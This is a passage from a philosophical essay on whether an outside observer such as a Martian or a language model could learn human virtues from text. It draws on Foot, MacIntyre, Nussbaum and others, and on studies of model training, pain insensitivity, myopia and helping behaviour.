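| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 60.8 | 71.6 |
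| Llama 3, 70 billion | 72.6 | 77.7 |

Most of the pull is already present in the base models, and further training strengthens it in all five. Human writing is one likely source of the pull in the base models, given how Bear and Knobe's participants used the word "normal", but Sivaprasad and colleagues leave the question open.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured how the second stage of training affects a model's predictions of what people do. They compared 120 base models with further-trained versions of the same models, using 10,050 decisions people made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's honesty or playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The base model predicted these decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People in repeated games hold grudges and treat others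 as they were treated, and further training seems to make models predict less of this behavior.

The result reversed when there was no history between the players. The further-trained model did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the second stage shifts a model from what people do towards what they endorse. However, their evidence covers two sorts of norm. In the one-off games, the further-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray your partner, which few raters would call good behaviour. So in those games the models may have moved towards textbook rationality rather than decency.

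People do not always approve of what is ideal, either. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* describes research on 6,874 pairs of answers, in which human raters nearly always chose the one that a base model had ranked as more likely. Raters like what is familiar, so training on their choices will reward conventional answers along with good ones.

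For someone using a model to observe human life, nearly all the evidence comes from the first stage of training. The second stage mostly affects which part of that evidence the model reproduces. We learn little when a chatbot says that parents should care for their children, because its developers would have trained it to say so even if the text from the first stage suggested otherwise. It is more useful to ask what in that text would support the answer.

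### Parents who neglect their children

Suppose a model learns about families from a thousand documents, mostly court reports, case files, memoirs and novels, and in 700 of them the parents neglect the child. A simple tally would support "parents neglect their children". The tally would overstate how common neglect is, because people write about shocking neglect more often than about ordinary care such as packing lunches. But even if seven parents in ten did neglect their children, that would not show that neglect is how human parents live, any more than the early deaths of most mayflies show that mayflies do not breed. The model also needs some sign in the documents that neglect is a defect, and not a harmless variation like whether a baby sleeps in its parents' bed or in its own room.

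Blame is the easiest sign of a norm to find. In novels, neighbours blame a mother for leaving a small boy alone for two days, but they don't usually blame her for where he sleeps. The same neighbours may also blame another woman for having a child without a husband. Blame shows that a community has a norm, but the norm may be foolish.

*Excuses* add the offender's own point of view. The father says he was ill, drunk or working nights. People make excuses for neglecting a child but not for feeding one, and a man who makes an excuse usually accepts that he should have acted differently. But he may just be afraid of the judge, since people also make excuses for breaking rules they despise.

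*Grief* depends less on rules. A fifty-year-old woman writes that she still hopes it is her mother whenever she hears a key in a lock. A two-year-old who wakes in an empty house cries before anyone has taught her what parents owe their children. This makes the documents more like the evidence the jellyfish diver had, since they record a need and what happens when nobody meets it. But people can also grieve for things they should never have had, as a slave owner might grieve for his lost estate.

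*Explanation* is the most useful of the four. Writers explain neglect by war, addiction or the parent's own childhood, and they use neglect to explain why a child is underweight, slow to speak or afraid of strangers. They rarely think ordinary care needs explaining. Together, these accounts describe how children develop and what cuts that development short, as entomologists do for monarch caterpillars. They also show what care is for, and so connect it with an Aristotelian necessity, something a child needs to grow up at all well.

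These signs can also distinguish real neglect from what only looks like it. A mother who works abroad for three years and leaves her children with their grandmother would count as absent in a tally. But her letters, the money she sends and the children's school reports would show that she hasn't neglected them.

The four signs can still mislead when they agree. For centuries, many writers blamed parents who would not beat their children. Those parents made excuses for their leniency, and preachers used it to explain why their sons behaved badly. A model trained on those books could conclude from the blame, excuses and explanations that good parents beat their children. The children's grief was evidence against this, but children published very little. To avoid the mistake, the model would have to check whether the preachers' explanation was true and whose testimony was missing. A historian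 could reasonably check both, and learning from text doesn't prevent a model from doing so, but it is much less likely to if it only continues the patterns in what it has read.

The glubbing experiment suggests a way to test this. Researchers could invent an island whose people keep an animal called a morrel, and write a few hundred letters and diaries by the islanders. In most of them, the keepers would fail to turn their morrels at night, then apologise to one another and explain why the animals are limping. The documents would contain no grades and never state the rule. If a model still answered "keepers turn their morrels", it would have recovered a norm that most of the recorded behaviour broke, which would show that it can learn what the islanders expect of a keeper. The test could also show whether the model can correct the islanders, if the documents included a false belief about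 what makes morrels limp and enough evidence to expose it.

### Learning from what people say

People write about what they did, what they regretted and what they got away with, as well as what they think is good. The objection that a model learns only what people say is good is therefore false if taken literally. Bear and Knobe's participants thought that the ideal number of lies was fewer than three a week and that the real number was about 24, and a model's training text contains plenty of evidence for both opinions.

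The objection is more serious if it means that a model has to take other people's word for everything. But human children start this way too. A three-year-old whose father tells her "we don't hit" believes it because he said so, and could not give a reason. Philosophers such as Thompson and McDowell, who think that moral knowledge comes from upbringing, have little reason to object that a learner started from testimony.

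The child and the model differ in what they can do next. The child hits her brother anyway, and he howls. She can now connect her father's sentence with her own hand and her brother's face, and the next time he corrects her, it is for something she did. A model in its second stage of training is also corrected. If it writes an answer that makes light of hitting, a rater may mark it down. But the rater is responding to a sentence, and no one has been hurt, so the correction can teach the model only what raters approve of.

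A child whose father tells her that boys don't cry can discover that he was wrong when she sees him cry at his mother's funeral. A language model can similarly use some testimony to correct the rest, for example by comparing what men say about boys with what they write in their diaries. It is harder to settle whether hearing her brother howl also taught the child something she could not have learned from a diary.

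## Must one be vulnerable to know the virtues?

The girl who hit her brother has probably cried herself and wanted someone to come, but a language model has never needed comforting. Several philosophers hold that virtues such as courage and generosity have a place in human life because people are weak and need one another. If they are right, a being without weaknesses would have no use for these virtues and might also be unable to understand them.

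### MacIntyre on dependence

Alasdair MacIntyre connects the virtues with weakness in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He complains that moral philosophers mention sick and disabled people almost only as possible objects of kindness, and write as if the kind people were always healthy adults. But everyone begins life unable to feed themselves, most people are seriously ill at some time, and many need as much care in old age as they did in infancy. People who care for others once needed care themselves and may need it again.

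People also depend on others to learn to reason. Humanum Review's *I Am My Animal Body* lists the abilities MacIntyre has in mind, such as reflecting on one's reasons, standing back from an immediate desire and imagining different futures. A two-year-old can do little of this. According to *Dependent Rational Animals* (2000), a review of MacIntyre's book of the same name, he thinks children need teachers generous enough to encourage them to think for themselves. Adults still need other people to discuss their reasoning with them and correct it.

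He concludes that human beings need two sets of virtues. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, he says that one set makes us "independent and accountable practical reasoners" and the other lets us acknowledge how far we depend on others. The first set includes justice, courage and practical wisdom. The second includes virtues of giving, above all a generosity that responds to how urgent the need is, without calculating what will come back. It also includes virtues of receiving. For example, a man recovering from a stroke, whose son feeds him soup too fast, needs to be grateful without resenting it and patient with inadequate help.

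Aristotle admired a "great-souled" man who likes to do favours but is ashamed to receive them, and who remembers what he gave better than what he got. MacIntyre thinks this man has an illusion of self-sufficiency. The great-souled man is wrong about his own past, and because he regards needing help as a failing, he is likely to misjudge what other people need. If he ran a hospital, he might pay for excellent surgeons but forget that someone has to help the patients eat.

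The great-souled man is as vulnerable as anyone else but mistakenly believes he isn't. An invulnerable observer who knew that humans are vulnerable would have no such false belief to protect. It might record that patients need help with eating simply because it saw what happened to those who got none.

MacIntyre's comparison of humans with dolphins suggests that an outsider can recognise dependence. Northcott's *Do Dolphins Carry the Cross* describes how MacIntyre draws analogies between human dependence and the nurturing behaviour of dolphins. Dolphins fall ill and suffer injuries, and they cannot flourish without help from other dolphins. Humans learned this without being dolphins, and have seen them hold an injured companion at the surface so that it could breathe. Perhaps we were quick to notice because we are also mammals that nurse our young and can drown, but an immortal observer could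 have learned that calves depend on their mothers by counting those that died without them.

In another passage on For Work / Against Work, MacIntyre writes that the flourishing of the very young, the very old, the sick and the disabled is "an important index" of how well the whole community is flourishing. A Martian could look for evidence of this, for example by finding out whether anyone visits the old people in a village. MacIntyre adds that a community flourishes insofar as people's needs give its members reasons to act. This is harder to see from outside, because someone who visits an old person may be hoping for an inheritance rather than responding to that person's needs.

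The dissertation *Living Well* objects that MacIntyre concentrates on dependence that is often a matter of circumstance, and proposes that virtue requires a right attitude to *inter*dependence. Someone who was never ill would still eat bread that other people had baked. So good health alone would not make a person self-sufficient, and only a god would be.

### Gods who return deposits

Near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what the gods do. Everyone supposes that they are supremely happy, but he thinks it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits. They cannot be brave, since nothing endangers them, or generous, since they have nobody to give to. Praising them for resisting bad appetites would be a poor compliment, since they have none. He concludes that their only activity is contemplation.

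Returning a deposit is much like returning a customer's overpayment. Both are acts of justice partly because people need their property and can lose it, but nobody can cheat a god out of anything it needs.

Martha Nussbaum's essay *Transcending Humanity* (1990) discusses the goddess Calypso's offer in the *Odyssey* to make Odysseus immortal if he stays with her. He chooses to sail home to a wife who will grow old. Nussbaum argues that much of what we admire in him would have no place in the life Calypso offers. A man who could not die could not risk his life for a friend, and parents would love their children differently if no harm could ever come to them.

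The claims so far are about which virtues an invulnerable being could *have*. Nussbaum makes a claim about knowledge when she discusses Christianity. She suggests that Christianity seems to concede that a fully just god must have understood human life in the only way anyone can, by living it, suffering and dying.

But in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum allowed that an all-knowing god would grasp the significance of human suffering without considering any risk to itself. She argued that human beings need the thought "this could happen to me" because without it they find it hard to care about strangers. This later view is more plausible. It treats vulnerability as an aid to limited minds. An invulnerable observer that was far from all-knowing would need some other aid, and the view leaves open whether any would work as well.

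### The argument against an invulnerable knower

Put together, these ideas suggest an argument:

1. To know a virtue fully is to see certain things as reasons, as the just debtor sees her debt as a reason to pay Sam.
2. One can learn to see such reasons only by living a life in which one's own good is at risk.
3. An invulnerable being has nothing at risk.
4. So an invulnerable being cannot fully know the virtues.

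Whether one must be vulnerable to know the virtues fully depends largely on what "fully" means. A man who is too frightened to go into a river after a drowning child does not act bravely, but he may know exactly what courage required, which would explain why he is still ashamed twenty years later. Lott and Hasselberger describe a heartless vet who treats animals excellently but would harm them if that paid better. He knows what is good for a camel, but the camel's good gives him no reason to act.

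If full knowledge includes being moved to act, the vet lacks it by definition. The argument would then show only that an invulnerable being does not have the virtues, which Aristotle had already said. The argument becomes more interesting if people who aren't moved eventually get cases wrong. The vet might well miss a problem that no owner would pay him to treat. But he would miss it because he is indifferent, and invulnerability can't explain his indifference, since he is as mortal as his patients.

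Medicine offers an objection to the claim that one can learn these reasons only by having one's own good at risk. Doctors can know what a disease does to people and what patients need without having had it, and many good midwives have never given birth. Defenders of the claim can answer that every doctor has been ill with something and so has experience to build on. Testing this answer would require people who had never experienced a whole kind of suffering.

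### People who have never felt pain

Some people never feel pain in any part of the body. Genetics Home Reference's *Congenital insensitivity to pain* describes their condition. They can tell hot from cold, but they don't notice that a drink is burning their tongue. The French neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues studied how people with the condition judge pain in others (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006, *Is pain the price of empathy?*).

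The blog post *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) describes the method. Twelve patients and a larger control group rated, from 1 to 10, how much situations such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller would hurt someone else. They also judged pain from people's faces, then watched clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly twisting an ankle. The clips did not show the injured people's faces or include their cries.

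| Task | How the patients compared with the controls |
|---|---|
| Situations described in words | No difference in ratings |
| Faces | Very similar judgments |
| Accidents without faces or cries | Lower and more varied ratings, with less distress |

Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also saw more pain in the faces and the accidents. The controls showed no such link. In a later review, *Empathie et douleur*, Danziger (2013) reports that patients with little empathy clearly underestimated other people's pain, while those with high empathy judged it correctly.

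The result for described situations is less surprising than it looks, because the patients had heard people complain about dentists all their lives, much as Collins's colour-blind players had heard people talk about colour. The accidents are a better test of what the patients could work out for themselves. But the study compared their judgments of the accidents only with the controls' judgments, and nobody asked the gymnast, for example, how much the injury hurt. Twelve patients are also too few to rule out small differences on the tasks where the groups seemed to agree.

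Danziger and two other colleagues then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls while they looked at injuries and at faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which are often associated with pain, became active in both groups. But activity in such regions is poor evidence that anyone is feeling or sharing pain. NOI Group's *Hard to ignore* quotes a different study, in which researchers applied painful stimuli to people with the condition and found normal activity across the brain's so-called pain matrix, although these people felt no pain.

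Danziger's team thought the activity might instead reflect how upsetting the scenes were. Jarrett adds that the patients may have drawn on their experience of grief or being left out. In the patients alone, empathy scores correlated with activity in brain regions that people use to take someone else's perspective.

In *Walking a fine line*, Newton (2013) infers from this research that doctors can feel for patients whose pain they have never had. That seems right, but it does not show that an invulnerable being could do the same. People with the condition are in more danger than most. Young children with it bite their own mouths and fingers, and repeated injuries often shorten patients' lives. They can also lose parents or friends. So the studies are evidence against the claim that one must have suffered in a particular way to recognise that suffering in others, but they are not evidence about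 someone who had never suffered at all.

Not everyone with the condition manages this easily. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man named Paul recalls breaking his own fingers as a child because his parents would not give him crisps before dinner. He says he finds it hard to show empathy to someone in pain. This is only one man's account, but it fits the wide spread in the patients' ratings.

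Being able to feel pain does not guarantee good judgment of other people's pain either. Danziger cites a study of an emergency department in which patients rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average and nurses rated it at 4.2. In another study, of 738 people who saw a general practitioner about pain, the doctor rated the pain more than 20 points lower than the patient did on a 100-point scale in 37 per cent of cases. Jewish doctors and midwives in Israel rated Bedouin women's labour pain lower than Jewish women's, though the two groups reported similar pain.

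The observer's relation to the person in pain seems to matter more. Danziger reports that relatives of people with chronic pain read pain in faces better than a control group did, while physiotherapists who treated such patients clearly underestimated it. Having a lot of pain oneself may even make it harder to recognize pain in others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* notes that researchers have linked chronic pain to reduced activity in the brain networks involved in empathy.

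All these studies measure how well people judge the amount of pain, which is only part of what a kind person needs to know. A dentist who knows exactly how much the drill hurts still has to decide whether to stop. But the results suggest that an observer without the relevant experience is most likely to go wrong when the sufferer gives no sign and nobody has described what is happening.

### What an immortal can lose

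The argument also assumes that a being nobody can injure has nothing at risk. Homer's sea goddess Thetis is a counterexample. In the *Iliad* she mourns for her mortal son Achilles while he is still alive, because she knows he will soon be killed. Lott and Hasselberger observe that in friendship one person's good becomes part of another's, and the same is true of a mother and her son. Thetis could therefore learn a good deal about loss even though she cannot die.

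The argument therefore applies only to a being that cannot come to harm and does not love anyone who can. It doesn't apply to the Martian, a living thing that can presumably starve or be injured. Of the outside observers considered so far, it could apply only to the language model.

If AI systems have no good of their own, as Lott and Hasselberger hold, then a language model has nothing to lose, though it may seem vulnerable because its developers can alter it or shut it down whenever they like. Their example is Replika, a companion chatbot with an estimated 25 million users. In early 2023 its maker, Luka, removed a feature that allowed erotic roleplay, and one user wrote that the change was "like losing a best friend". Lott and Hasselberger say that the users had reason to be upset for themselves, but that it would be deeply confused to think the change had hurt the chatbot.

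Lott and Hasselberger use this point to argue that nobody can be friends with such a program. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, know and welcome this care, and share some part of their lives. Critics of AI companions usually object that a chatbot doesn't care about its user. Writers such as the roboticist Kate Darling and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker have answered that we can care about something that doesn't care about us. Lott and Hasselberger reply that caring about a friend means caring about the friend's good, and a chatbot has none for us to care about. We can be fond of a chatbot, as some people are of old cars, without being a friend to it.

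They add that people like AI companions partly because the companions demand no sacrifice and cannot reject them. They argue that these relationships therefore do little to teach patience, forgiveness or courage. Their argument is about users, but if they are right that nothing can harm a chatbot, the chatbot hasn't learned these virtues from experience either. It has never had to forgive anyone, and what it can tell us about forgiveness comes from people who have had to forgive.

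Whether that is a serious handicap depends on how much those people put into words. Suppose a widower asks a model for quick recipes and mentions that he now eats standing up. A friend who had lost her own husband might realise that he can't bear to sit at the table. The model has no such memory, though it may have read a memoir by someone who also ate standing up. The hard cases would be those in which the man mentions only the recipes, as the silent accidents were for Danziger's patients.

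Lott and Hasselberger might be wrong about AI agents, since an AI could perhaps come to have a good of its own, so that shutting it down would be a loss to it. It would then be vulnerable, but that alone might teach it little about human virtues, because its makers could restore it from a copy and it would never have been a baby who depended on others to feed it. If only dependence like ours can teach these virtues, then the argument excludes not only invulnerable beings but also a Martian who is easily hurt but whose kind hatch fully grown and never meet their parents.

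## Could an outsider find that most humans are defective?

A Martian that lived among people for long enough might decide that most of them are defective as human beings. Foot's theory allows this, because natural norms are not averages. As Lockhart and Lott pointed out, biologists would not change their description of the protein skeleton in a pig's red blood cells even if a disease deformed it in 99 per cent of pigs.

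But those biologists studied the cell before the disease appeared. A Martian that landed afterwards would see ninety-nine deformed skeletons for every sound one, and could easily mistake the deformed ones for the healthy ones. To find its mistake, it would have to ask what the skeleton does. The skeleton supports the cell's membrane, so cells with a deformed one would tend to break up early and leave the pig short of breath. If a drug cured the disease, and the treated pigs grew new cells of the rarer shape and began to run about, the Martian would have good reason to change its mind.

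### Short-sighted schoolchildren

Something similar has happened to children's eyes. In China, 49.9 per cent of students were short-sighted in 2025, down 3.7 percentage points from 2018, according to Xinhua's *China sees falling myopia rate among students* (2026). That may be an overestimate, because a tense focusing muscle can make a sound eye look short-sighted. *Prevalence of myopia in Chinese children and adolescents* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used eye drops to relax the muscle, and estimated that 30.1 per cent were short-sighted.

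Myopia rates are much higher among older students. *儿童青少年近视防控现状分析与对策思考* (2026), an investigation in the Chinese Communist Party's journal Qiushi, lists national targets for 2030 of under 60 per cent in middle school and under 70 per cent in high school. Nobody takes those targets to describe healthy eyes. Rates also differ widely between countries. *The global landscape of myopia prevalence and its social determinants* gives 94.9 per cent for Japanese junior high-school students and 11.4 per cent for Germans under 18, though the studies behind these figures differ in method and in the children's ages.

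Doctors call short-sightedness a defect, and they can defend this without counting how many people have it. One reason is that the eye's normal development has been interrupted. According to Qiushi, a newborn's eyeball is short, which makes the baby long-sighted by about three dioptres. The eye normally uses up this reserve slowly and comes into focus for distant things around puberty. Long hours of close work from an early age use it up too soon, and many children now become short-sighted between six and ten. The other reason is that a short-sighted eye fails at part of its function, since people need to see across a road as well as read a page.

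Finally, more eyes develop properly when adults remove the obstacle. An eye that has grown too long doesn't shrink, so the improvement appears in younger children who aren't yet short-sighted. In a trial that Mingguang He and colleagues published in 2015, some schools in Guangzhou added 40 minutes outdoors to each school day. Over three years, 30.4 per cent of their first-graders became short-sighted, compared with 39.5 per cent in schools that kept their usual timetable.

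A child with sound eyes can read too, so a short-sighted child has lost distance vision and gained little for it. Severe short-sightedness also raises the risk of going blind. Both facts count against the view that the eye is simply adapting to a life of reading.

By the same tests, some common conditions are not defects. Most of the world's adults cannot easily digest the sugar in milk. Their bodies make much less of the necessary enzyme after early childhood, as other mammals' do after weaning, and they live well on other food.

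### Indifference to strangers

Suppose the Martian notices that most people in a city walk past a stranger who has collapsed. It wants to know whether this is a common defect, like short-sightedness, or normal for humans, like giving up milk.

The Martian could look for evidence in how humans develop. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that 22 of 24 eighteen-month-olds helped an unfamiliar adult at least once, for example by handing back a marker he had dropped. If most adults no longer help in this way, the Martian can't tell from that change alone whether city life interrupted the growth of a human capacity or whether people outgrow an infant's helpfulness as they outgrow milk. It would need to know what a fully developed adult is like, which is the point in dispute.

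It is harder still to identify a failed function. The stranger on the pavement plainly comes to harm, but the people who walk past may see, digest and sleep as well as anyone. Foot would say that concern for others is like a bee's sting, which serves the nest. To agree, the Martian must first decide that looking after strangers is part of human life in the way that defending the nest is part of a bee's. It can establish that nearly everyone is at some time a stranger in need, and that people die where nobody stops. But as with the two market traders, these facts do not show that a person who accepts help and never gives it is the defective one.

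Recovery is a good test in some cases. A woman with depression may stop caring about strangers, as well as her friends, work and food. When the depression lifts, her concern returns with her appetite, and she says that she had been ill. Her indifference was part of a wider breakdown, which the Martian could recognise much as it recognised the sick pigs. If an indifferent man is otherwise healthy, the Martian must first decide which changes would count as recovery. If he joins a church and begins visiting the sick, his sister may see this as a recovery, while his old drinking companions may say that the church has manipulated him.

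### Late for a talk

Hurry can keep people from helping, and experimenters can add or remove it. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent students of Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to another building to give a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials pass by a man whom robbers have left half dead, and then a Samaritan stops for him. On the way, each student came upon a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

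Ten per cent of the students who had just heard they were late offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were on time and 63 per cent of those with a few minutes to spare. Speaking about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference, and the students' answers to a questionnaire about their religion did not predict who would help.

Situationist philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and John Doris take such results to show that conduct depends more on small details of the situation than on character. If so, reliable virtue is very rare at best. The seminary study is weak evidence for this. It included only 40 students, and the 10 per cent was a single person. Darley and Batson also watched each student only once, so they could not tell whether any student was reliably kind.

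The students who hurried past were not necessarily callous. Academy 4SC's *The Good Samaritan Experiment* reports that Darley and Batson attributed their behavior to conflicting obligations, since the experimenters were relying on them to arrive on time. Batson and others tested this explanation in 1978 with 40 students at the University of Kansas. Students seldom stopped if they were late for something they thought vital, but usually did if they had time to spare and were on their way to something unimportant.

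Another of the situationists' favourite experiments has held up less well. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, and had a woman drop a folder of papers as each caller left. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who found nothing. Two other teams tried and failed to repeat the result, in 1974 and 1977.

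Hurry does not always make people less generous. In a 2012 study, people who had to decide quickly were more likely to cooperate. Many laboratories later repeated the study jointly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, about 65 per cent of participants did not keep to the time limits, and the result depended on whether the analysis included them.

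Research that follows the same person from one test to the next provides better evidence. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Darley and Batson note that a child who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next, though a 1963 reanalysis found some underlying consistency. This fits the view in Church Life Journal's *Neither Virtuous nor Vicious* that virtue and vice are both rare, and that most people's fairness and generosity vary with their surroundings.

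Some situationists go further. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Character as Moral Fiction* describes an argument that innate biases make the central Aristotelian virtues impossible for the vast majority. Foot can accept that few people are virtuous much more easily than she can accept that most people cannot be. Few mayflies breed, but many of those that die early would have bred if nothing had eaten them. If most people could not become just under any upbringing, however, it would be strange to say that justice is characteristic of human beings.

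### Rare as a skill is rare

Lott replies to the situationists in *Situationism, Skill, and the Rarity of Virtue* (2014) that virtue may be rare in the way that skill is rare. Few people play the violin well, for example, because it takes good teaching and years of practice. Nobody concludes that violin playing is a myth or that beginners should aim at something else.

The comparison explains why virtue might be scarce, but it doesn't make lacking virtue any less of a defect. Lott, in *Does Human Nature Conflict with Itself?* (2013), had already pointed out that someone who is no good at carpentry is not a defective human being, whereas someone without justice is. He also held that a virtue, unlike a special skill, is available to any normal adult who has had the environment and upbringing that human life presupposes. On this view, virtue seems more like speaking a language, which nearly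 every child learns to do, than like playing the violin.

Lott could answer that the conditions for virtue are much rarer than the conditions for speech. A child raised by wolves might never learn to talk, and Lott allows that most people may live in circumstances that are abnormal for their kind. This answer is consistent, but an outsider should be wary of it, because anyone could protect any account of human nature by calling the circumstances abnormal wherever people failed to fit it. To make the claim testable, Lott would have to say in advance which conditions virtue needs. The Martian could then find people who had grown up in those conditions and see how they turned out, as the Guangzhou trial did for eyesight.

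### Callicles's natural history

Callicles also thought that society was full of stunted people, but he meant the just ones. He and Thrasymachus both denounced justice as "an artificial brake on self-interest", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles defends this view by appealing to nature. He says that the stronger rule the weaker and take the larger share, both among animals and between cities. In his account, people catch the best of their young early, like lion cubs, and tame them with talk of equality, but now and then one is strong enough to break loose and become the master.

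Callicles can argue that most humans are defective by using the same tests that doctors use for short-sightedness. He can say that lessons in justice interrupt the development of strong children, whom he compares to lion cubs, and leave them unable to do what a sound man can. He tells Socrates, for example, that Socrates could not even save himself if someone dragged him into court on a false charge. Callicles can also say that a man who throws off this training has recovered.

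An outsider could first check the facts behind this argument. The toddlers who handed back the marker were too young to have been taught about equality, so training cannot be the only source of people's concern for others. Lions are a poor example, since lionesses hunt together and nurse one another's cubs. The master needs guards who keep their word and cooks who don't poison him, so he can live as he does only if most people don't.

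Callicles could accept this last point. Cuckoos live off birds that raise their own chicks, and an ant colony needs many workers but few queens. Perhaps human beings also come in two forms, the masters and the rest. The Martian could then look for a difference between them. A cuckoo hatches from a cuckoo's egg, and in many ant species a larva becomes a queen because the workers feed it differently. Tyrants and their subjects start out as the same sort of child, and a tyrant who loses his army is soon hard to tell apart from other people.

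He might also appeal to people's admiration for conquerors. Lott considers whether our admiration for Napoleon makes will to power a human virtue, and suggests that what we admire is Napoleon's determination, endurance and daring, all of which could serve better ends. The Martian could check this by asking Napoleon's admirers whether they admire the same daring any less in a lifeboat crew.

None of this would force Callicles to give in. He thinks that living well means having large appetites and the power to satisfy them, and the Martian has no measurement that counts against this view. The Martian can show Callicles that he is wrong about lions and that the master he admires depends on other people's justice. But Callicles can reply that depending on just people is no reason to become one.

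### A disorderly species

Foot and Callicles agree that there is a sound way for a human being to be, but Bernard Williams doubted it. In a passage that Lott quotes, Williams writes that human beings are "to some degree a mess" because their capacity for culture developed so fast that no form of life is likely to satisfy them entirely. If Williams is right, the Martian should not report that most humans are defective, because there is no single sound condition to fall short of.

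Hursthouse answers that we cannot read human history without relying on our ethical beliefs. This does not satisfy Lott. He thinks her case depends on treating Williams as a moral nihilist, a charge that Williams can avoid. Andreou adds that Hursthouse defends a claim Foot does not, that natural goodness and a flourishing life go together.

Lott agrees with Williams that if having courage meant lacking kindness, everyone would be defective in one way or the other. The standard would contradict itself, so it couldn't be used to evaluate anyone. But he thinks the evidence doesn't establish that courage and kindness are incompatible. Evolution may have left us with both aggression and sympathy, but these are tendencies, which virtues are supposed to correct, so a conflict between them doesn't show that any virtues conflict.

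Hard choices do not show it either. Lott imagines a gifted young writer in a small village, whose parents have a crippling disease and whose sister is mentally disabled. His family may die if he leaves to study, but if he stays, he will spend years farming and never develop his talent. Lott compares him with a wolf that can escape a trap only by severing its leg. Traps are not part of how wolves live, and Lott thinks the writer's loss comes from his circumstances, not from human nature.

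An outsider could test this reading. If the village got a clinic and a paid carer, and the writer could then be both a loyal son and a good writer, Lott would be right about him. If people still had to give up one virtue for another under every arrangement anyone tried, Williams's view would be much more plausible.

Lott also discusses a tool that must be curved to prune a tree and straight to measure its branches. He argues that neither shape is enough to make the tool good, so neither is a virtue, and the tool is not an example of conflicting virtues. The same would be true of human traits if human beings were like this tool. This saves his definition of virtue but concedes Williams's point, since no such tool could be sound. Lott admits that he does not know how to refute someone who thinks that human beings are like this. He sees no good reason to believe it, because the supposed rivals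 to the familiar virtues, such as Napoleon's will to power, do not seem to him truly admirable.

### An observer with no stake

People are not impartial judges of whether most humans are defective. Someone who walked past a sick man yesterday has a motive to think that everybody does it and that it is no great fault. The Martian has no such motive. A language model has no past conduct to excuse either, but it may repeat excuses made by the people whose writing it was trained on.

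But the jellyfish diver at first judged a sound umbrella jelly by the standard of another species, and any severe observer could make the same mistake. A Martian whose own kind always stop for strangers, for example, could judge us by that standard. If nearly every human fails it, the Martian should doubt the standard before concluding that most humans are defective.

An optician can use an eye chart to check whether half a class is short-sighted, but the Martian has no such test for indifference and no experience of human life to compare with what it sees, so it has to rely on the people it is judging. It could ask the seminary students who walked past the man in the doorway how they felt about it that evening. If most of them were ashamed, this would support the diagnosis that their indifference was a defect. If they were not bothered, the Martian might be wrong about human beings, or the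 defect might also have affected the students' judgment, and the Martian would have trouble telling which.

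## Is there one human life form across cultures?

If the students who hurried past were not bothered, the Martian could look at how people behave elsewhere. The jellyfish diver did this when she was unsure about her first reef, and the second reef helped because the jellies there lived the same way. A second human town would help less. Its people might own no land, let a man have several wives, or think it rude to thank anyone for food, and a third town would be different again. An observer who tried to write one natural history for them all might end up describing human teeth and bones but not how people should live. "Human being" would then be like "jelly", a name that covers many kinds, each with its own norms.

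### Two sound kinds of caterpillar

Andreou (2006), in *Getting On in a Varied World*, argues that a single species can have more than one sound way of living. Her best example is a moth that produces two broods a year. The spring caterpillars eat catkins, the drooping flowers of oak trees, and come to look like them. By summer the catkins have gone, so the second brood eats leaves and comes to look like twigs. What a caterpillar eats in its first three days determines which form it takes, and neither form is a defective version of the other.

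Andreou then imagines the shumans, a two-legged species that needs both just and unjust individuals to survive, and in which early experience determines who becomes which. If humans were like them, Foot could be right that we need justice but wrong to call injustice a defect. An individual might even be just on some occasions and unjust on others without being defective, just as a mother bird may bravely drive a predator from her nest but do nothing while an older chick kills the youngest. Birds that try to rear every chick do not always raise the most.

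As evidence that people are inconsistent too, Andreou cites the experiment with dimes in telephones, which later teams failed to replicate, and the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards turned cruel within days. Researchers have since found that the experimenters coached the guards. Her claim doesn't depend on either study, because there are familiar examples of people who are kind at work and spiteful at home, but it is harder to show that their spite serves any purpose in human life.

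Andreou does not discuss cultures, but her argument extends to them because a culture is part of a child's early environment. Perhaps the children of cattle raiders grow up fierce and the children of farmers grow up patient, and both are sound.

One possible reply also draws on the caterpillars. Both broods fit a single natural history, in which the caterpillar looks like a catkin in spring and like a twig in summer. So a varied species can still have one life form if a single account explains when each variety appears. But Foot needs more than this, because on such an account human beings might be just in some conditions and ruthless in others. She would also have to show that ruthlessness is no part of human good even where it helps people to survive and have children.

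### Finnish and Old Irish

Thompson had already compared practical reason with language. The human power to learn a language evolved and belongs to the life form, while Finnish and Old Irish are products of history. A human who never learns any language has a natural defect, but one who speaks no Finnish does not. Similarly, the power to bind oneself by one's word may belong to the human life form, while oaths, handshakes and signed contracts are products of history.

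Thompson argues against theories that imply human beings might reason about action only in some periods, just as they have had banks only in some periods. If practical reason were like banking, a natural history of human beings would leave it out.

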